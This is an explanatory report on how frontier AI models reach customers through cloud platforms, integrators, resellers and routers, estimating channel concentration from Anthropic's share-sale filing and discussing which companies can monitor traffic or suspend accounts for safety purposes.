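# How concentrated the distribution of frontier AI models is among cloud partners and resellers, and what that does to safety measures

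## How frontier models reach their users

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The provider is the company that develops such a model and sets the rules for its use. It usually keeps the model on servers and sells access to it. A customer's software sends a prompt over the internet, the model generates a response, and the customer pays by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long.

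Providers sell some of this access themselves and leave the rest to intermediaries, the companies between the provider and the end customer. A cloud platform lets customers buy model access through an account they already have with a cloud company. The main platforms for frontier models are Amazon Bedrock, from Amazon's cloud business AWS; Microsoft Foundry, on Microsoft's Azure cloud; and Google Cloud's agent platform, formerly Vertex AI. An integrator builds a model into its own product, such as a coding tool, or into a client's systems, as a consultancy does. A reseller sells access to a model it did not develop, and a router gives access to many providers' models through one account and interface.

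Google is both a provider and an intermediary. It sells its own Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

To stop a user from misusing a model, a company has to see what the user is doing, or at least be able to cut off the user's access. The route a request takes determines which company can do either.

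### One request, four routes

A claims handler at a Dutch insurer might paste a medical report into a work tool and ask for a summary. In the simplest arrangement, the insurer has a direct account with the model's provider. The insurer accepts the provider's terms, the provider sends the bill, and the prompt goes to servers that the provider operates. AWS says in a guide for start-ups that Anthropic runs its own direct interface and that the data sits outside AWS. The provider may not own the servers it operates, since providers rent a great deal of hardware. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate, for instance, that most of Microsoft's AI computing capacity goes to OpenAI under long-term contracts.

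On the direct route, the provider can also read the traffic and close the account, though staff rarely read the traffic themselves. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), which applies to the company's most capable models, no employee can open stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags something, and a log records every access.

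The insurer may prefer to buy through its cloud account. Employees then sign in with their existing credentials, the model is billed on the cloud invoice, and the spending counts towards any sum the insurer has promised to spend with the cloud company. Amazon (2026) cites these advantages in advertising OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Which company holds the contract for the model and which company runs it depend on the cloud and the provider.

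With an integrator, the handler may not know which model she is using. Her claims software has a button marked "summarise", and the insurer's contract and bill come from the software company, which has an account with a cloud platform or a provider. One of Bolt's executives, for example, told Microsoft that Bolt runs on Anthropic's models in Azure. The rules reach customers through these contracts. *Additional AI Terms* (2026), published by the software company Hyland, makes the models Hyland supplies through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and the model makers' own terms, so Hyland's customers are bound by the rules of companies with which they may have no account.

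Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, let a customer use Claude to power products for its own users. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, and Anthropic may suspend its access if any user breaks the usage policy. The customer can close that user's account, but Anthropic's right to suspend applies to the customer's account, which may serve thousands of other people.

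Resellers and routers add a further link. The same AWS page carries Anthropic's ban on reselling its services "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". Where a provider does approve, the paperwork can get intricate. AWS's *Tax Help for Buyers* covers the case of a Colombian consulting partner selling through Amazon's marketplace: AWS sends the commercial invoice while the consultancy remains the legal seller. (The rule is for software, data and services in general, and has nothing specific to AI models.)

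Public evidence on routers is thin. The clearest example is a customer testimonial in Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, where an engineer at the router OpenRouter describes buying Claude through AWS for "OpenRouter and our users". If the Dutch insurer used this route, the handler's prompt would pass from the insurer to OpenRouter, then through an AWS log-in to servers run by Anthropic. Anthropic deals with OpenRouter as the account holder, and the testimonial does not show how much Anthropic learns about the insurer, let alone the handler. Some resellers operate without permission, in which case the provider may not know that the route exists.

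### Two legal forms of cloud sale

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as its own service under a licence that runs through 2032 and has been non-exclusive since 27 April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Until then, no other cloud company could offer OpenAI's programming interface. The revised terms also end Microsoft's payments to OpenAI from its AI revenue.

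Microsoft's catalogue separates the models that Microsoft hosts and sells under its own product terms from those that partners supply, and OpenAI's models are in the first group. Microsoft promises that prompts and responses are not available to OpenAI and that the hosted models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft also does the daily work of policing how the models are used on Azure. Its filters check each prompt and response as the model works. Its abuse-monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns and may select a sample for review, first by other software and then, where necessary, by authorised Microsoft employees, who for European deployments are located in the European Economic Area. Some customers get Microsoft's approval to switch off data storage and human review for abuse monitoring. If abuse recurs, Microsoft can throttle or suspend the account.

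Claude on Bedrock follows the other form. Anthropic is the seller of record, meaning the party that legally sells to the end customer, regardless of who sends the bill. The listing in Amazon's marketplace, *Claude (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, is labeled "Sold by: Anthropic" and "Deployed on AWS". Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms. The Dutch insurer's contract under those terms is with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, though AWS sends the invoice. As Ontiveros and colleagues understand the deal, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, and AWS earns a fee for the infrastructure plus either a distribution fee or a share of the revenue.

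AWS uses both forms. Anthropic, Cohere and Stability AI sell their own models on Bedrock, while AWS sells those from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. OpenAI's position is less clear. AWS lists itself as the seller of OpenAI's models, but as of June 2026 that entry covers only the gpt-oss family, whose weights anyone can download. Ontiveros and colleagues report that OpenAI has adopted the same form as Anthropic for its frontier models, though this is an analysts' account, not a published contract.

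On Bedrock, the seller of record generally does not see what its customers do. Cohere sells its own models there, but its terms give it only usage figures, with no access to customer data outside support cases. For Claude, AWS says that it processes the data on Bedrock and does not share it with Anthropic. AWS's service terms, as archived by the tracking site ConductAtlas, let it tell a provider about a customer's use of a model so long as it leaves out the content. Since June 2026 there has been an exception for Anthropic's most capable models, which it calls covered models. Customers who use them must accept 30 days' storage of prompts and responses.

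Anthropic therefore has rights over Bedrock customers whose use of its models it can't fully see. It may ask customers to verify their identity and explain their use, and it may suspend those who break the rules. But AWS runs the accounts and the machines, so Anthropic presumably needs AWS's help to enforce a suspension.

OpenAI is even further removed from its models on Bedrock. According to OpenAI's guide, AWS manages log-ins, account access and billing, and by default shares no prompts or responses with OpenAI. For certain GPT models, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days and automatically searches it for abuse. AWS also decides which customers may have zero data retention for those models, meaning that nobody stores their prompts and responses after processing. When GPT-6 Astra became generally available on Bedrock on 8 September 2026, Amazon stressed that customers did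 not have to share data with OpenAI to use it.

### Who operates the service

The seller and the operator of a model can be different companies, and the operator probably matters more for safety. AWS allows a direct comparison because it offers Claude through two services. AWS operates Bedrock itself, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, which it launched in May 2026 (InfoQ, 2026).

The insurer logs in through AWS and gets its invoice from AWS whether it uses Bedrock or the newer Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock, AWS also runs the model, sets the usage quotas and acts as data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does these three things on machines it manages, and data may leave AWS, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS lists both companies as data processors for this service,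 which is mostly consistent with Anthropic's description because Anthropic handles the prompts and responses while AWS handles billing and identity data.

Sign-up also works differently on Claude Platform on AWS. The customer creates an organisation in Anthropic's own system and enters its name, type, country and intended use, so Anthropic knows from the start who the customer claims to be. By completing the form, the customer accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy.

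Customers have reasons to want either version. New features always or nearly always reach Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as Anthropic's direct service. But AWS calls it a third-party offering, excludes it from its standard compliance certifications, and points customers who need AWS as the sole data processor to Bedrock. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ (2026), said Bedrock's entire value lay in being a neutral place between companies and model providers. A provider that wants to monitor for misuse is asking for access to that neutral place. Customers can choose between the two services even for the same model, as with Claude Fable 5, a covered model that AWS launched on both in June 2026.

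Microsoft Foundry offers Claude as a partner model, which Microsoft bills through its marketplace and Anthropic supplies under its own terms. Microsoft acts as data processor for most partner models of this type. For Claude, Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, even though Claude runs on Azure machines, as Verdict reported. Anthropic's automatic safeguards can also flag content for its own reviewers, in which case customer data may leave Azure. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a big Dutch bank, bars Anthropic's models on Foundry because of concerns about data handling. This is one anonymous comment, but it illustrates how data access that helps a provider detect misuse can also drive customers away.

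The table lists the answers for each route. The last two rows rely partly on inference from how such services work, because few of their contracts are public.

| Route | Who signs the contract with the customer | Who sends the bill | Who runs the model | Who can read the traffic | Who can close the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
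| Cloud platform: OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Cloud platform: Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic for the model, AWS for the cloud account | AWS | AWS | AWS; separate rules for covered models | AWS; Anthropic has a contractual right to suspend |
| Cloud platform: Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic for the model, AWS for the cloud account | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS controls the log-in |
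| Cloud platform: Claude in Foundry | Anthropic for the model, Microsoft for the cloud account | Microsoft | Anthropic, on machines in Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic for Claude, Microsoft for the cloud account |
| Integrator's product | Integrator | Integrator | Provider or cloud company | Integrator, and whoever runs the model | Integrator for one user; provider or cloud company for the integrator as a whole |
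| Reseller or router | Reseller or router | Usually the reseller or router, sometimes a cloud marketplace | Provider or cloud company | A router that relays the prompts, and whoever runs the model | Reseller or router for one customer; provider or cloud company for its whole account |

### Safety measures, and the question of share

A safety measure is anything a provider does to prevent or detect harmful use. The main kinds are these:

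- Training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests.
- Classifiers are separate programs that check prompts and responses and then block or divert the dangerous ones; on Claude Fable 5, harmful requests about cybersecurity or biology go to an older model, Opus 4.8.
- Identity checks establish who a customer is, and may decide what it can buy: Anthropic reserves Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without those limits, for a small group of vetted customers.
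- Log review searches stored prompts and responses for misuse that no single request would reveal, such as someone sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works.
- An account ban cuts off a customer that has broken the rules.
- Withdrawal takes a model off the market for everyone.

Each of these measures except training requires action after the sale, and the table shows that someone other than the provider must often take it. How much that matters could depend on the intermediary's channel share, the part of a provider's sales, tokens or users that passes through it. If a cloud platform carries half of a provider's traffic, runs the provider's classifiers properly and keeps the logs, one agreement protects half of all use of the provider's models. Getting the same coverage through fifty small resellers would be far more complicated. But if the platform refuses,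 half of all use lacks these protections, and the provider may be unable to afford to stop selling through it.

The share of traffic carried by one or two intermediaries may not be enough to determine whether concentration matters for safety. If AWS carried a very large part of Anthropic's sales through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would still run the model, see the prompts and hold the customer's details. The same share through Bedrock would leave most of that to AWS.

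## How much of a provider's sales each intermediary carries

If a provider sells $100 of model access and $30 of it passes through one cloud platform, that platform has a channel share of 30% by revenue. Channel share can also be measured by tokens or users, and the results can differ a good deal. Most public figures use revenue.

Two numbers summarise how concentrated the channels are. The share of the largest intermediary shows how much the provider would lose if that company stopped selling its models. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) covers all the intermediaries at once by adding up the squares of their percentage shares:

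HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 100² = 10,000 when one seller has the whole market, 5,000 when two sellers have half each, and 10,000/*n* when *n* sellers have equal shares. Squaring the shares gives extra weight to large ones, so two sellers with 80% and 20% have an HHI of 6,800.

The HHI depends heavily on which sellers it covers. Suppose a provider makes 95% of its sales itself and 5% through a single cloud platform. The HHI among its cloud platforms is 10,000, the maximum, yet losing that platform would cut the provider's sales by at most 5%. An HHI among intermediaries therefore means little without their combined share of the provider's sales.

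The same dollar can also pass through two intermediaries. Bolt runs on Claude in Microsoft's cloud, so its spending counts towards both Microsoft's channel share and Bolt's. The shares of cloud platforms and integrators can therefore add up to more than 100%, and they should not be combined in one HHI.

### Anthropic's cloud sales

The fullest figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October. A month earlier, Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) described a confidential draft. The percentages and total revenue below are from the public filing, as reported by Financial Express. The dollar amount of cloud sales for 2025 is from Reuters, and the other dollar amounts were calculated by multiplication.

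| Period | Total revenue | Cloud share | Sales through clouds | Clouds included | Possible share of the largest cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million | Amazon, Google | 5.5–11% |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million | Amazon, Google | 16–32% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | about $2.16 billion | Amazon, Google | 23.5–47% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | 16–48% |

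The share of sales made through cloud partners rose steeply for two years and then levelled off. In 2025, sales through cloud partners grew about 17-fold, while all other sales grew about ninefold. Since then, both have grown quickly and at nearly the same pace.

The combined share rose by only one percentage point after Anthropic signed its cloud deal with Microsoft in November 2025. Microsoft may still have been a small seller in early 2026, or it may have won customers who would otherwise have bought through Amazon or Google.

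To tell which, one would need each cloud's share. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting on the public filing, gives only the combined figure, as do Reuters and Financial Express. The 335-page prospectus may contain a breakdown that the reporters did not report.

Anthropic has since amended the filing several times, most recently on 17 November in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The 2 November amendment added results through September. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic* both cover those results. They give revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026 but no newer figure for the share of sales made through cloud partners.

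AWS bills for both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, so the 48% presumably includes both. The difference between them matters for safety because Anthropic generally sees the prompts only on Claude Platform on AWS, but the 48% isn't broken down by how customers divide between the two.

The other 52% includes people and companies using Claude themselves, but also integrators with direct accounts, whose own customers Anthropic may know little about, and any resellers who have signed up directly. The share of sales in which some company stands between Anthropic and the person typing the prompt must therefore be higher than 48%, by an unknown amount.

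### What the missing split leaves open

Three clouds together carry 48% of Anthropic's sales. The split among them isn't available, but the largest must carry at least 16% of all sales, which is what each would carry if the split were equal, and at most 48%.

The HHI among the three clouds can range from about 3,333 (3 × 33.3²), if they split cloud sales evenly, to nearly 10,000, if one cloud takes almost all of them. The table below shows these two extremes and two invented splits between them. Its last column uses each cloud's share of all Anthropic's sales, instead of its share of cloud sales, and doesn't add a squared share for Anthropic's direct sales.

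| Each cloud's share of all sales | Largest cloud | HHI among the clouds | Sum of squares, on all sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16%, 16%, 16% | 16% | 3,333 | 768 |
| 24%, 16%, 8% | 24% | 3,889 | 896 |
| 36%, 9%, 3% | 36% | 6,016 | 1,386 |
| 48%, 0%, 0% | 48% | 10,000 | 2,304 |

If Anthropic's largest cloud carries 16% of its revenue, Anthropic could lose that cloud and keep more than four-fifths of its revenue. If the share is close to 48%, the cloud could refuse a safety measure with some confidence that Anthropic would go on selling through it, because Anthropic would lose almost half its revenue by leaving.

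The limits for 2025 are narrower because there were only two clouds. The larger carried at least 23.5% of Anthropic's sales, and the HHI between them was at least 5,000. Both minimums fell once there was a third cloud, but this doesn't show that concentration fell, since Amazon could have carried 30% of Anthropic's sales in both periods.

Amazon is probably the largest of the three. Ontiveros and colleagues describe Bedrock as far bigger than the rival platforms and see Google adding much less capacity to the platform where it sells Claude. Microsoft started late. If Amazon carries at least half of the cloud sales, it carries at least 24% of Anthropic's total. That guess is reasonable but rests largely on one research firm's model of the industry.

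### Gross and net revenue

Dividing Amazon's revenue from Bedrock by Anthropic's total revenue might narrow the range. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Bedrock was on pace to bring in $5.5 billion a year. They believed that 80% to 90% or more of its customers used Anthropic's models.

The two companies may be counting different things. Suppose the Dutch insurer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud. In accounting terms, a principal, which supplies the service to the customer, books the whole $100 as revenue (gross accounting). An agent, which arranges the sale for someone else, books only its fee (net accounting).

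Anthropic treats itself as the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service, according to Reuters. On a $100 sale through a cloud, it books the full $100 as revenue and records the cloud's distribution fee, about $16 on average in 2025 by Reuters' calculation, as a marketing cost. If it deducted the fee first, it would report about $84 of revenue and the same profit. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes the same treatment for all three clouds and cautions against comparing the results directly with those of most listed software companies.

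("Delivers the service" is an accountant's phrase here. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model and holds the prompts, so a company can be the principal in a sale without being able to see what it has sold.)

If AWS is the agent, it books only the distribution fee and a charge for computing as revenue from the insurer's $100. The deal Ontiveros and colleagues describe would fit this treatment, though they don't explain how they count the $5.5 billion. Customers may therefore spend much more on Bedrock than AWS books as revenue. Bedrock also sells other companies' models, which creates an error in the other direction. The 80–90% doesn't correct for these sales because it is a share of customers, not of spending.

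The percentage also depends on the period used. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, or $18.9 billion annualized, and $5.5 billion is 29% of that. But Anthropic was growing so fast that Ontiveros and colleagues put its annual run rate at $30 billion after the same quarter, and $5.5 billion is 18% of that. Neither percentage is the share of Anthropic's sales that goes through Amazon.

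Gross accounting also raises the clouds' share of sales. Reuters estimates that Anthropic paid the clouds about $351 million in fees in 2025. Excluding those fees, sales through the clouds were $1.81 billion of a total of $4.23 billion, or 43% instead of 47%.

The gap between the clouds' gross and net shares is larger for the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times reports that fees to channel partners, a group that includes the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that went to the three clouds, their net share was about 38%, compared with a gross share of 48%. Other partners must have received some of it, so the net share was probably somewhat higher. Still, the clouds' net share may have fallen between 2025 and early 2026, even though their gross share rose slightly.

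The gross figure is more useful for assessing safety, because a prompt carries the same risk regardless of who keeps the fee. The net figure is closer to what Anthropic would lose if it left a cloud and its customers didn't follow.

OpenAI, which has an interest in the question as a competitor, told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting method inflates revenue by billions of dollars, Reuters reported in June 2026. Anthropic replied that it follows established practice. The fees for 2025 are too small to account for a difference of that size, but those for the first half of 2026 are large enough.

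### Why customer figures miss the clouds

Companies that sell shares usually warn investors about their dependence on large customers, and Anthropic's dependence looks fairly low. In 2025, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest together made up about 25%. Someone who read only these figures might conclude that no company was involved in more than a tenth of Anthropic's sales in those nine months.

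The clouds are missing because of how the contracts work. Anthropic is the seller of record on Bedrock, so the Dutch insurer is Anthropic's customer even though AWS sends the bill. If ten thousand companies buy in this way, Anthropic gains ten thousand customers, and AWS is not among them. AWS would count as a customer only for the Claude access that it buys for itself. (The clouds do some of this: Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" in the filing.)

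Under a different contract, AWS could buy access from Anthropic and resell it in its own name. AWS would then be the customer, and the filing would very likely list it as the largest one, even though prompts would take the same route as they do now.

The HHI shows how much the two views differ. When the five largest customers hold 25% and none holds more than 10%, the squares of their shares add up to at most 10² + 10² + 5² = 225. The fifth-largest can hold no more than 5%, so nobody outside the top five can either, and all the remaining customers together add at most 75 × 5 = 375. The HHI across Anthropic's customers is therefore no higher than 600. Measured against all sales in the same way, the three clouds alone add up to at least 768. Even the most even split among the clouds is more concentrated than the least even split among customers. (The customer figures cover nine months and the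 cloud figures six, but the gap is wide enough that this probably doesn't matter.)

Anthropic's accounts show that at the end of 2025 it was waiting for $909 million in payments. The clouds were responsible for collecting 60% of this, up from 42% a year earlier. Both percentages are well above the clouds' share of revenue in the same years, so they overstate how much of Anthropic's sales the clouds carry. One likely reason for the gap is that many direct customers pay by card and owe nothing at the end of the month. Another is that sales were growing quickly, so the last weeks of the year had a large effect on the amount owed.

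Integrators show up more clearly in customer figures. A company that buys Claude in its own name for a coding tool counts as one customer, even if a million programmers use the tool. Either of the two customers that each made up 12% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or about $550 million, could have been such a company. They could also have bought through a cloud, in which case their spending is already part of the 47%. Adding their combined 24% to the 47% could therefore count the same sales twice, so these figures don't show that four companies controlled 71% of Anthropic's sales.

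The largest customer's share fell from 12% to under 10% because Anthropic's other sales grew faster, not because the largest customer now spends less. If five customers account for 25% of sales, the largest accounts for at least 5%, or at least $1.66 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is three times what either of the two largest customers spent in all of 2025.

Large customers' share of revenue also fell during 2026. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five generated 79% of revenue in the third quarter, leaving 21% for the top five. The top five's share was about 25% over the first nine months, which implies roughly 29% for the first half if the same five companies led throughout. The cloud share stayed at 48% in that half. A provider can therefore spread its sales over more customers without depending less on the companies that bring them in.

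### Revenue, tokens, users and dangerous uses

Revenue is a good measure of bargaining power, because a provider considering leaving a cloud will think about the revenue it would lose. It is a weaker measure of how much activity passes through each channel, because models differ in price. Sacra lists prices of $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $10 for the more capable Fable 5.1, with output prices in the same ratio. If one channel sold five tokens of Sonnet for every token of Fable that another sold, the two would have equal revenue, but the first would carry 83% of their combined tokens.

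Subscription revenue doesn't reflect usage, since a person on Anthropic's $200-a-month Max plan pays the same however much she uses it. In 2025, subscriptions brought in $789 million, and customers who paid by use brought in about $3.8 billion. If the clouds sold only pay-by-use access, they carried about 57% of that revenue, ten points more than their share of all revenue. That assumption is probably close to the truth because cloud platforms mainly sell metered access, though some subscriptions may also pass through them.

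Tokens would be the natural measure of how much traffic a provider's classifiers have to check. The companies that run the models must count tokens to bill for them, but a total for each channel is hard to find. Token counts are also a poor measure of risk, because a coding agent reading a large set of files may use millions of tokens on harmless work, while a dangerous question about biology may take fifty.

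The clouds would look far less important if measured by number of users instead of sales. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, generated 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. About 40 million smaller customers generated the other 26%, an average of about $230 each. Most of these are presumably individuals who signed up with Anthropic directly. A count of customers also treats an integrator as one, however many people use its product. The consultancy Deloitte, which has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, may be a single account in Anthropic's books.

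The number of users matters most for identity checks, because a provider has to identify each user itself or rely on someone else to do it.

A safety team would most like to know the share of dangerous use that passes through each channel. The nearest public figure is Anthropic's estimate, reported by Sacra, that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms generated 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion. The estimate doesn't measure dangerous use alone, because it also includes breaches of commercial terms, such as reselling without permission.

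The 7% figure also has no breakdown by channel, and the clouds' 48% share does little to narrow the possibilities. Because 7% is much smaller than 48%, all of the offending customers could have bought through the clouds, or none of them. A count by channel from Anthropic would not fully settle the matter, since Anthropic finds fewer breaches where it sees less of what customers do. A low number of known offenders on Bedrock could mean that Bedrock's customers behave well, or that AWS does not share their prompts with Anthropic.

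### OpenAI, Google and the others

OpenAI's case is almost the reverse of Anthropic's. Microsoft's licence was exclusive until April 2026, so the HHI among OpenAI's cloud sellers was 10,000 by contract. That figure means little without the share of OpenAI's sales that went through Microsoft, which is missing.

That share was probably smaller than Anthropic's 47%, at least when measured by users. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, most of whom presumably use OpenAI's own website or app. Ontiveros and colleagues describe OpenAI's business as leaning towards consumers, and Anthropic's as mostly API access and sales to companies.

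OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to a statement that the journalist Ed Zitron revealed and the *Financial Times* verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats the figure as reported rather than filed. OpenAI has delayed its IPO until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so it has not yet had to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's.

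Even a full set of accounts might understate how much use of OpenAI's models goes through Azure. Microsoft sells the models as its own service, so it would book the customer's $100 as its own revenue, and under the revised terms it no longer passes any of that on to OpenAI. Millions of people could use OpenAI's models through Azure while Azure's share of OpenAI's revenue stood near zero. For OpenAI, then, tokens would be a much better measure than revenue.

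Google needs other clouds less than Anthropic or OpenAI does. As of May 2026, Ontiveros and colleagues found Claude and OpenAI's models on both AWS and Microsoft's cloud, and Gemini only on Google's. If Gemini was on no other cloud platform, outside clouds carried none of its sales. Google also reaches users directly through the Gemini app, which passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. Google still sells to integrators, but the available evidence does not show their share of Gemini's use.

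Even rough figures are missing for xAI, the maker of Grok, and the French company Mistral, but their absence doesn't suggest that either company sells mostly direct to customers. AWS sells Mistral's models on Bedrock, so it may well count as Mistral's customer for those sales, and a list of Mistral's largest customers could include the cloud provider that Anthropic's list leaves out.

Evidence on individual integrators is scattered. Sacra mentions a multiyear, $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the data company Snowflake. Even if all of that money had arrived in the first nine months of 2026, it would have made up only 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue. Coding tools could account for much more, judging by the two 12% customers, but their own sales don't reliably show how much they buy from any one provider. Cursor's Composer 2.5, for instance, is built on an open model from the Chinese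 company Moonshot, so a programmer who works with Composer may send nothing to Anthropic or OpenAI.

Routers publish more about tokens than most companies do, but their rankings compare models within one router and don't measure the router's share of a provider's sales. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that tokens don't translate directly into requests, users or spending. Calculating OpenRouter's share of Claude's use would require dividing its Claude tokens by all the Claude tokens sold anywhere. Some of OpenRouter's purchases would also appear among the cloud sales, because it buys Claude through AWS.

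## Why sales concentrate in a few cloud companies

Any company can open an account directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, but both also sell through Amazon and Microsoft, and Anthropic sells through Google too. An exclusive contract partly explains how OpenAI's cloud sales developed, but Anthropic's grew without one.

### Exclusive rights

For about three years, Microsoft was the only outside cloud company that could sell OpenAI's models, so businesses that wanted to buy them through a cloud account needed one with Microsoft. Superhuman, the software company formerly called Grammarly, went to Microsoft for AI services for this reason, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere*. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reports that Amazon lost business as a result.

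The arrangement ended on 27 April 2026. Besides making Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, non-exclusive and ending Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, the new agreement has these terms, according to OpenAI (2026):

- OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud.
- OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities they need.
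- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before, up to a total cap.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the agreement as a trade in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return stopped paying OpenAI for the products it resells. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are 20% of revenue. It also reports that a clause has ended under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights if OpenAI's board decided that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence.

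The announcement doesn't give the length of Azure's head start, and the exception to it is oddly worded. The Next Web paraphrases the exception as "cannot or chooses not to", which would let OpenAI launch elsewhere whenever Microsoft declined a product, but OpenAI's own wording seems to require both conditions.

Amazon announced the next day that it would sell OpenAI's models. Some were available in preview immediately, and the most powerful were due within weeks. Amazon could move this fast because it had been preparing since February, when it committed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI committed to spend $100 billion on AWS over eight years.

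OpenAI and Amazon also built a product together, Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task with many steps, and this product keeps track of the agent's memory, tools and permissions from one step to the next. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave Amazon exclusive rights to sell it. Under the terms announced in April, Microsoft can't stop OpenAI from selling through other clouds, but OpenAI could still have promised Amazon not to sell this product elsewhere. The Next Web writes of Amazon's "exclusive or preferred access" to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but access to the models themselves can't be exclusive, since Microsoft sells both. Even without an exclusive clause, a customer who builds agents on a system designed for AWS would have to do some work to move them to another cloud.

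OpenAI's cloud sales went to Microsoft and not to Amazon because Microsoft had exclusive rights, but exclusivity doesn't explain why so many customers want to buy through a cloud. Anthropic was selling through both Amazon and Google by 2023, so neither had exclusive rights, and the clouds' share of its sales still rose from 11% to 47% in two years. When OpenAI became free to sell through any cloud, Amazon, already one of Anthropic's main distributors, was the first new seller.

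### What customers gain

Suppose the Dutch insurer has promised to spend $10 million with AWS this year in return for a discount, but is on course to spend only $9 million. It will owe AWS the remaining $1 million anyway. Buying $1 million of Claude through AWS would therefore add nothing to its total costs, provided the purchase counts towards the promise, while buying the same amount directly from Anthropic would add $1 million.

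At the end of September 2026, AWS customers had committed to about $578 billion in spending that they had not yet made, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic accounted for 19% of that. OpenAI and other AI companies presumably account for much of the rest, so the total is only a rough guide to how much ordinary businesses have committed. How much of Claude's cloud revenue comes from such commitments is unknown.

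Buying a model through AWS also saves the insurer work on approval. Before the insurer sends medical reports to a new supplier, its lawyers have to negotiate a contract and its security staff have to check where the data goes. They have already done most of this for AWS. A model on Bedrock can use the security settings and compliance certificates that the insurer already has in place, although this depends on who operates the service, as with Claude Platform on AWS.

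Much of the testimony about these advantages comes from sellers. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told Bloomberg Television that customers had asked for OpenAI's models "for a really long time". Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said that business customers wanted the models in an environment they already knew and trusted. Customers' choices are better evidence. Superhuman chose Microsoft, and Anthropic's cloud sales have grown even though those customers could have bought from Anthropic directly.

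Anthropic also gains the clouds' sales staff. In the confidential draft of its prospectus, it counted distribution through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as a strength, because together they reach existing customers on a scale that it believes no single organisation could easily match. (The account is from 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, on a Chinese financial news site.)

All this favours clouds that already have many business customers, but Oracle and others have those too. Ontiveros and colleagues argue that Amazon, Microsoft and Google stand out because they have access to the frontier models, which bring in the vast majority of the industry's revenue from API access. In May 2026 they estimated that the three companies sold more than $10 billion of model access a year, while Oracle and the newer specialist AI clouds sold practically none. Independent services such as Together AI and Fireworks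 mostly offer open models. A customer who wants Claude or GPT through a cloud therefore goes to one of the big three, which gives the model providers little reason to spend time on a fourth.

### Computing power

A provider needs computing power for every response its model gives. It can lease machines for several years and run its own service on them, but then it pays for the machines even if customers don't come. Or it can let a cloud company supply the machines and sell the model's output to the cloud's customers. The provider then pays more for the computing power it uses but avoids an expensive multi-year contract. Ontiveros and colleagues see getting computing power this way as one of the two main attractions of a cloud sale for a provider, along with the cloud's customer base.

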